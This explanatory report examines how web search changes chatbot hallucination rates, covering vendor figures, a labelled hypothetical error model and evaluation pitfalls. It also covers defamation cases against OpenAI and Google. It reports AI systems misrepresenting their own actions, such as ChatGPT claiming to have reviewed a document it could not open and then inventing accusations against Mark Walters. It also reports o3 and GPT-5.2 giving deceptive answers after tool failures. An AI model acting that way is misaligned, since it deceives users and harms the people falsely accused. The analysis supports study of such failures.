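Without search, GPT-5.1 made fewer major errors than GPT-5, but with search it made more. A test without search would therefore have been a poor way to choose between them for a product that uses search.

OpenAI also reports that, with browsing on, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than 1% of its output in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events. Search cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 47% on OpenAI's everyday prompts, but by only 29% in the harder test by Fan and colleagues.

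Later announcements mostly compare a new model with an old one. In March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*, OpenAI's new model hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor when using the web and 19.7% less when relying on memory, in areas such as medicine and law. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how much search helps, but they do imply that the ratio of errors with search to errors without it fell by about 9% (0.732 ÷ 0.803 ≈ 0.91). OpenAI says in *GPT-5.3 Instant* that the model is better at balancing what it finds online with what it already knows.

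In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This too compares two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, such as wrongly saying it can open a user's calendar, and not false claims about the world, such as an invented criminal conviction. The figures are in the list of alignment results, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. It says Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor to make such claims, which matches the fall from 12.2% to 4.2%.

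OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of accuracy on facts about the world. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did both substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is a sensible way to check whether known mistakes persist, but it doesn't compare search on with search off, and OpenAI warns that the error rates it measures are far higher than in ordinary use.

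Anthropic's recent results, such as those on AA-Omniscience, are for closed-book questions, which models answer without search. Public evidence on the effect of search is therefore about a year behind the latest models.

### Calculating a combined error rate

A single error rate for a search-backed model hides several different situations. Sometimes the model doesn't search, sometimes it searches and finds the answer, and sometimes it searches and finds nothing useful. If it searches on a share s of questions and a share g of those searches succeed, then

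error rate = (1 − s) × m + s × [g × r + (1 − g) × f]

where m is the error rate from memory, r the error rate after a successful search, and f the error rate after a failed one.

Suppose a model searches for 80% of questions and finds the answer in 90% of its searches. It errs on 40% of the questions it answers from memory, 3% of those where the search succeeds, and 50% of those where the search fails. A higher error rate after a failed search than from memory is realistic, since related text that lacks the answer can make a model more willing to guess. Now suppose the model learns to abstain when it lacks evidence, which cuts the 40% and 50% error rates to 10% each.

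| What the model does | Share of questions | Errors per 100 questions | Errors per 100 questions with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without searching | 20% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Searches and finds the answer | 72% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Searches and finds nothing useful | 8% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | 14.2 | 5.0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show which improvements would matter most. More than half of the errors come from the fifth of questions on which the model didn't search. Always searching would cut the overall error rate from 14.2% to 7.7%. Making every search succeed would instead cut it to 10.4%, and reading good evidence perfectly would cut it only to 12.0%. Always searching and abstaining after failed searches would cut it to 3.7%.

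Of every 100 questions, the model now declines to answer at least nine that it used to get wrong. It would surely also withhold some correct answers, a loss the table does not show.

Of these figures, the search success rate is the most likely to be lower for little-known people. If only half the searches succeed, the total error rate rises to 29.2% without abstention but to 7.2% with it, so abstention prevents more errors when searches find less evidence.

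Such a model can make more errors with search than from memory alone. If it always searches and a fraction g of searches succeed, its error rate is 0.03g + 0.5(1 − g), which exceeds the 40% error rate from memory when g is below about 21%. Searches about a private person with almost no online presence could succeed less often than that, but they would raise the error rate only if the model guesses more readily after a failed search than it would have without searching.

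### Where search gives little or does harm

In a few paired comparisons, search did not reduce errors. With browsing on, o4-mini's error rate on LongFact's questions about concepts rose from 2.3% to 3.1%, and gpt-5-thinking-nano's stayed at 0.9%. Fan and colleagues also found small increases in errors for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but these results suggest that search helps little when a model is already accurate on the subject or when the sources are hard to interpret.

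A search tool is also of little use to a model that can't use it well. *CAFE* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on hard research questions with a fixed library of documents to search. The model gave exactly the right answer to 4.4% of the questions, and to 7.7% after it was trained to search better.

The most direct harm occurs when a search fails and the model answers as though it had worked. OpenAI tested this by giving its models questions that required browsing and making the browsing tool fail. In 61% of cases, o3 misrepresented what it had done or what it knew, for instance by inventing an answer. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 11%. In the December 2025 tests, OpenAI measured rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

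OpenAI ran a simpler version of this test for GPT-6 Astra, counting how often a model failed to mention that its search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this ten times as often as Astra. The improvement matters because users may trust a guess more when they think the chatbot looked it up.

Strict format rules can make a model less likely to abstain when evidence is missing. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive answer 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict format rules, such as asking for only an integer. According to OpenAI, the model put following the instruction ahead of abstaining. Asking for Varnholt's university "in one word" might cause the same behaviour after a failed search, although OpenAI tested missing images, not missing web pages.

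### What these comparisons cannot show

A model's error rate with web search can change from one test to the next even if the model stays the same, because a page may disappear, a search company may alter its ranking, or someone may correct an article. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) avoids this by using a fixed collection of documents, including some that support the answer and others that are misleadingly similar. It finds that a better search system raises accuracy and reduces the number of searches an agent needs, so a result obtained with one search engine may not hold for another.

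Using a fixed document collection has a drawback for questions about obscure people, because the collection is guaranteed to contain the answer. Testing what happens when the answer is missing requires removing the supporting documents, as *LiveBrowseComp* did.

Automated graders are another source of error. OpenAI had people check claims that its grader had extracted from everyday conversations, and they agreed with the grader on whether a claim was true only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed, so human judgements are an unreliable standard here. At error rates near 1%, a few wrong decisions per thousand claims can noticeably change the result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* mentions that other models detected the errors and could themselves be wrong.

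A grader also needs search. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge InstructGPT's claims from memory, it accepted so many that the estimated FActScore was 82.1%, nearly twice the 42.5% from human graders. When ChatGPT was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate was 47.6%. But a grader that searches may favour models that search, because both can find the same inaccurate page. If a website wrongly gives Varnholt's university as Leiden, a search-backed model may repeat the error and the grader may mark it true. A closed-book model that guesses Delft does not get this advantage. If the grader finds no page about her, it would have to mark an invented university "unsure", so how that label is scored matters most for people about whom models have the least information.

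Leaked test answers also exaggerate the benefit of search. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model with search can find the answer key. If this happened on 5% of questions, and the model would have got 40% of those wrong from memory, search would appear to remove two errors per 100 questions without making the model better at research. On one biology test, OpenAI blocked certain websites from the search results, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. FActScore has a milder version of the problem even without a leak, because a search would return the same Wikipedia page that the original method used for marking.

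Companies also test under favourable conditions. In the tests on everyday prompts reported in its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI used the highest available reasoning setting and turned search on. Someone using a faster setting may get a less careful answer, and in ordinary use the model may answer without searching.

Error rates from the same company may not be comparable, even when they seem to come from the same test. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, with browsing on, made errors in 4.5% of its claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses to everyday prompts. AIGazine reported that the figures for the same model that December were 1.1% and 7.3%. A real change in the model is unlikely to have cut the share of false claims by three-quarters while raising the share of responses with a major error by half. The prompts, the grader or the definition of a major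 error had probably changed. Such a change could easily outweigh the effect of search in a comparison that took the figure with search from one report and the figure without it from the other.

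## Cases in which models invented accusations against real people

Language models falsely accused the American radio host Mark Walters, the US senator Marsha Blackburn and a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. In each case the model apparently answered without search. Such errors are hard to trace because the answers lack the links that often show where a search-backed chatbot got a false claim, and companies don't publish their logs. These three cases still left enough evidence to work out roughly what happened. Nobody outside the companies can see what happened inside the models, so any account of what would have prevented the errors is an inference from the questions and answers.

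### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on SAF's board, wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint that opened the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange, citing the chat log.

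Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and gave it only a link to the document. His version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and it replied that it could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described allegations of embezzlement against an unnamed SAF treasurer. He asked once more whether it could read the link, and it said yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters, who hosts radio shows about gun rights. Walters had never been SAF's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling its money.

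According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then supplied the complete text of a complaint from a lawsuit that does not exist and gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated case. When Riehl objected that the answer had nothing to do with the document, ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

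ChatGPT probably drew on the wording of the link. It contained "saf.org" and "Complaint", which was enough to identify the file as a legal complaint connected with SAF without opening it. Embezzlement by a treasurer is a plausible subject for such a complaint, and Walters is well known in gun-rights circles. A model could combine these associations without having seen a text that accused him.

Riehl's two chats come close to a controlled comparison. On the same day, he asked the same chatbot to summarise the same document, and it succeeded when it had the text and failed when it had only the link. He tried each only once and pressed harder in the second chat, but this is good evidence that the missing text was the main problem. A tool that opened the link would probably have prevented the error.

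Abstention would also have prevented the false accusation against Walters. ChatGPT declined at first, but answered when Riehl repeated the link. An ordinary program could have checked whether the model had received any text from the document before allowing a response that claimed to have reviewed it. OpenAI's expert told the court that monitoring the accuracy of answers in real time was not technically feasible, but this narrower check requires no information about Walters. It would still be useful for models with search, which sometimes answer as though a failed search had worked.

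### The ruling and the dispute over disclaimers

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023. In May 2025, a Georgia court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which means that it decided the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the court's three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl already knew what the lawsuit was about.
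- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who said that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.
- Walters admitted that the answer had done him no harm. He also could not claim punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make false statements. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. It also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false.

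The court's reliance on warnings is the most contestable part of the ruling. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) supported neither side but argued that reasonable users could believe ChatGPT. OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable, and here ChatGPT contradicted its own statement about what it could do. That contradiction is hard to dismiss because the court counted ChatGPT's first reply about the link as a warning, but in the next reply ChatGPT wrote that it had reviewed the document.

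Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI mentions this in a footnote and argues that no reasonable user would have read the answer that way. But Riehl had the real complaint, sat on SAF's board and had known Walters for more than a decade. An employer checking a stranger's name would have had much less reason to doubt the answer. Riehl found within an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

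Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the ruling offers limited lessons because Walters's claim was so weak. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits will fail. He also points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, largely sets the industry standard against which the court judged it. Musser and colleagues would instead have courts ask whether specific design and oversight decisions were unreasonably risky. Under that approach, Walters could have challenged the decision to release a chatbot that would claim to have read a file it couldn't open.

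The Munich court gave less weight to the reader's ability to check the claims, but the facts of the two cases differed. The publishers in Munich had complained to Google before suing, while OpenAI first learned of the error about Walters when he sued.

In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects that a claimant in England would also struggle on these facts, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the claim. Tedone thinks the real test will come when people rely on a false answer or spread it widely. After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said they were considering their options, the ABA Journal reported. Tedone's review, published 14 months later, mentions no appeal.

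### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, learned how Gemma, Google's family of small open models, had answered when asked whether she had been accused of rape. In a letter to Google, Blackburn (2025) reports that Gemma described an accusation from a 1987 campaign for the state senate. There has never been such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, which led to error pages and unrelated stories. Dead links suggest that the model was writing from memory, since a search would normally return pages that exist.

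The day after Blackburn's letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from its AI Studio website, which is meant for developers. It said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool", according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. Developers could still use Gemma through a programming interface.

Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) describes a letter in which Google's Karan Bhatia wrote that problems arise when consumers use small open models as factual assistants and "when users enter a misleading premise". He denied political bias and said the same thing happened with the names of people with other political views.

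Blackburn did not accept this. She saw a pattern of bias against conservatives and cited false claims that Gemma had made about the activist Robby Starbuck. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) argued that the error was avoidable, because Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She also objected that removing Gemma from one website did not contain the problem, because developers had already built it into hundreds of applications.

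The evidence on political bias favours Google. Castro reports in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* that the model gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. Changing only the name is the right way to test for bias, but Castro gives no counts, so the test could have missed a modest difference in how often the model accuses members of each party. Blackburn's examples can't establish a difference either, because they include only conservatives.

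Blackburn has a better case that Google could have avoided the error. Castro found that only the smallest version of Gemma 3, with a billion parameters, gave the false answer, and argues that such a model is not built to be a factual reference. Its size does limit how many facts it can store. But the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B apparently abstained on nearly every AA-Omniscience question, so a small model can be trained to decline to answer.

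Bhatia also excuses Gemma's error too readily by referring to a misleading premise. Naming a crime may have encouraged a false answer, but the question was whether an accusation existed, and it did not assume that one did. Gemma could have answered it directly with "I know of no such accusation."

Abstention was probably the most important missing defence. Search would have found plenty of reliable material about a senator, including the correct year of her campaign, but probably no page stating that nobody had accused her of rape, so the model would still have had to report that it had found no such accusation. A program that tested the links would also have caught the invented articles without having to check whether the accusation was true.

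Gemini's better answer doesn't show which of these defences matters most, because Gemini is a different model with different training and Blackburn does not say whether it searched. For an open model like Gemma, training has one clear advantage over search and checks, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. Whatever the model learned in training about abstaining comes with the weights, at least until someone trains it further.

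Starbuck was already suing Google in a Delaware state court when the company withdrew Gemma from AI Studio. Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that he is seeking damages for false accusations of sexual crimes that Gemma and Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made against him. If the case reaches a judgment, it could show more than Walters's did about how courts treat harm from such accusations.

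### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT for information about himself. It replied that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. The accusation was false, but the answer also contained accurate personal details. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, a European privacy organisation that took up his case, reports that ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

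The true details made the false claim more dangerous, because someone who knew Holmen would have recognised him from them and might have assumed that the rest of the answer came from the same source. If the home town and family had been wrong, that reader could have dismissed the answer as being about somebody else.

It is unclear where ChatGPT got these details. They may have been in its training text, since local news stories and public profiles often mention families. Holmen may also have revealed them himself. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, he had earlier asked about his brother and discussed other things in the same chat, and noyb published only a screenshot of the false answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off, but ChatGPT could still have used earlier messages from the same chat.

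A third possibility is that the details matched by chance. Suppose an invented family and home town match the real ones in one of every 1,000 biographies. If ChatGPT invents 10,000 biographies, about ten will match, and the people they describe have the most reason to complain.

The source of the accusation against Holmen is also unclear. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting his name with a murder, so a mix-up with someone of the same name is unlikely. By contrast, Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had covered the crimes that Microsoft's Copilot said he committed. noyb says the false answer about Holmen could be reproduced from other accounts, but it has not published evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

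After the incident, OpenAI updated ChatGPT so that it searches the web when users ask who someone is. ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb. DLN News (2025) reports that a couple of later queries about him produced other errors but not that one. This is weak evidence that search prevented the accusation, because OpenAI had also updated the model.

ChatGPT lacked search, which would probably have helped by giving it something accurate to repeat. Declining to answer would have been more reliable, since a search for a private person may find almost nothing. Developers could also bar a chatbot from stating that anyone has a criminal conviction unless it can cite a source. That rule would have blocked the answer about Holmen however few pages mentioned him, but it would not stop a chatbot from misreading a page about someone else.

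On 20 March 2025, noyb announced a complaint to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. noyb argues that OpenAI violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, and that a disclaimer does not remove this duty. It asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI told The Decoder that it was still reviewing the case and pointed to a web page where people can request corrections or deletions. It is unclear whether Datatilsynet has reached a decision.

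Deletion may not accomplish much if ChatGPT made up the story as it wrote. Although noyb worries that the false information remains inside the model, there may never have been a stored record linking Holmen to a murder. In that case, OpenAI would need to change how the model behaves when it lacks information. In an earlier case that noyb brought over a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. Blocking protects only the person who complains, so the model could still invent claims about other people.

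### What individual cases can show

These three cases show that models have invented serious accusations that no known source had made. The chat log in the Walters case is also decent evidence of how this happened, because it records the accurate summary, the refusal and the invention that followed. The evidence about Holmen is much weaker, because the screenshot leaves out the earlier messages and readers cannot tell what prompted the answer.

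None of the cases shows how often such errors happen. An invented accusation becomes public only if someone notices it, objects and attracts attention, which is easier for a senator or a radio host than for most people. The number of harmless answers is also unknown. Musser and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ChatGPT had more than 200 million users a week. If one user in 100 asked one question about a real person each week, an error rate of one in a million would produce about two answers a week containing an invented crime, and a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 200. Either rate could produce the handful of cases that became public.

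Failed attempts to reproduce an error are also easy to overinterpret. OpenAI stressed that Riehl and Walters both re-entered the original prompts the next day and did not get the accusation again. If the error has probability p on each attempt, the chance of not seeing it in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)^n

Even if ChatGPT accused Walters half the time, there would be a 25% chance that neither of two attempts produced the accusation. It would take about 300 attempts without an accusation to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The Decoder's attempts are even harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had changed by then and the original conversation was not available to repeat.

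The cases are also limited as evidence about chatbots today. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old when the court ruled, and the version of Gemma that accused Blackburn was far smaller than the leading chatbots.

To measure how often chatbots invent accusations, researchers would have to choose people at random, including private ones, and ask about each of them many times, with neutral and leading questions and with search on and off. Checking the answers would be difficult because a grader usually cannot confirm that a private person has no criminal record, but the grader could still count every accusation for which the chatbot had no source.
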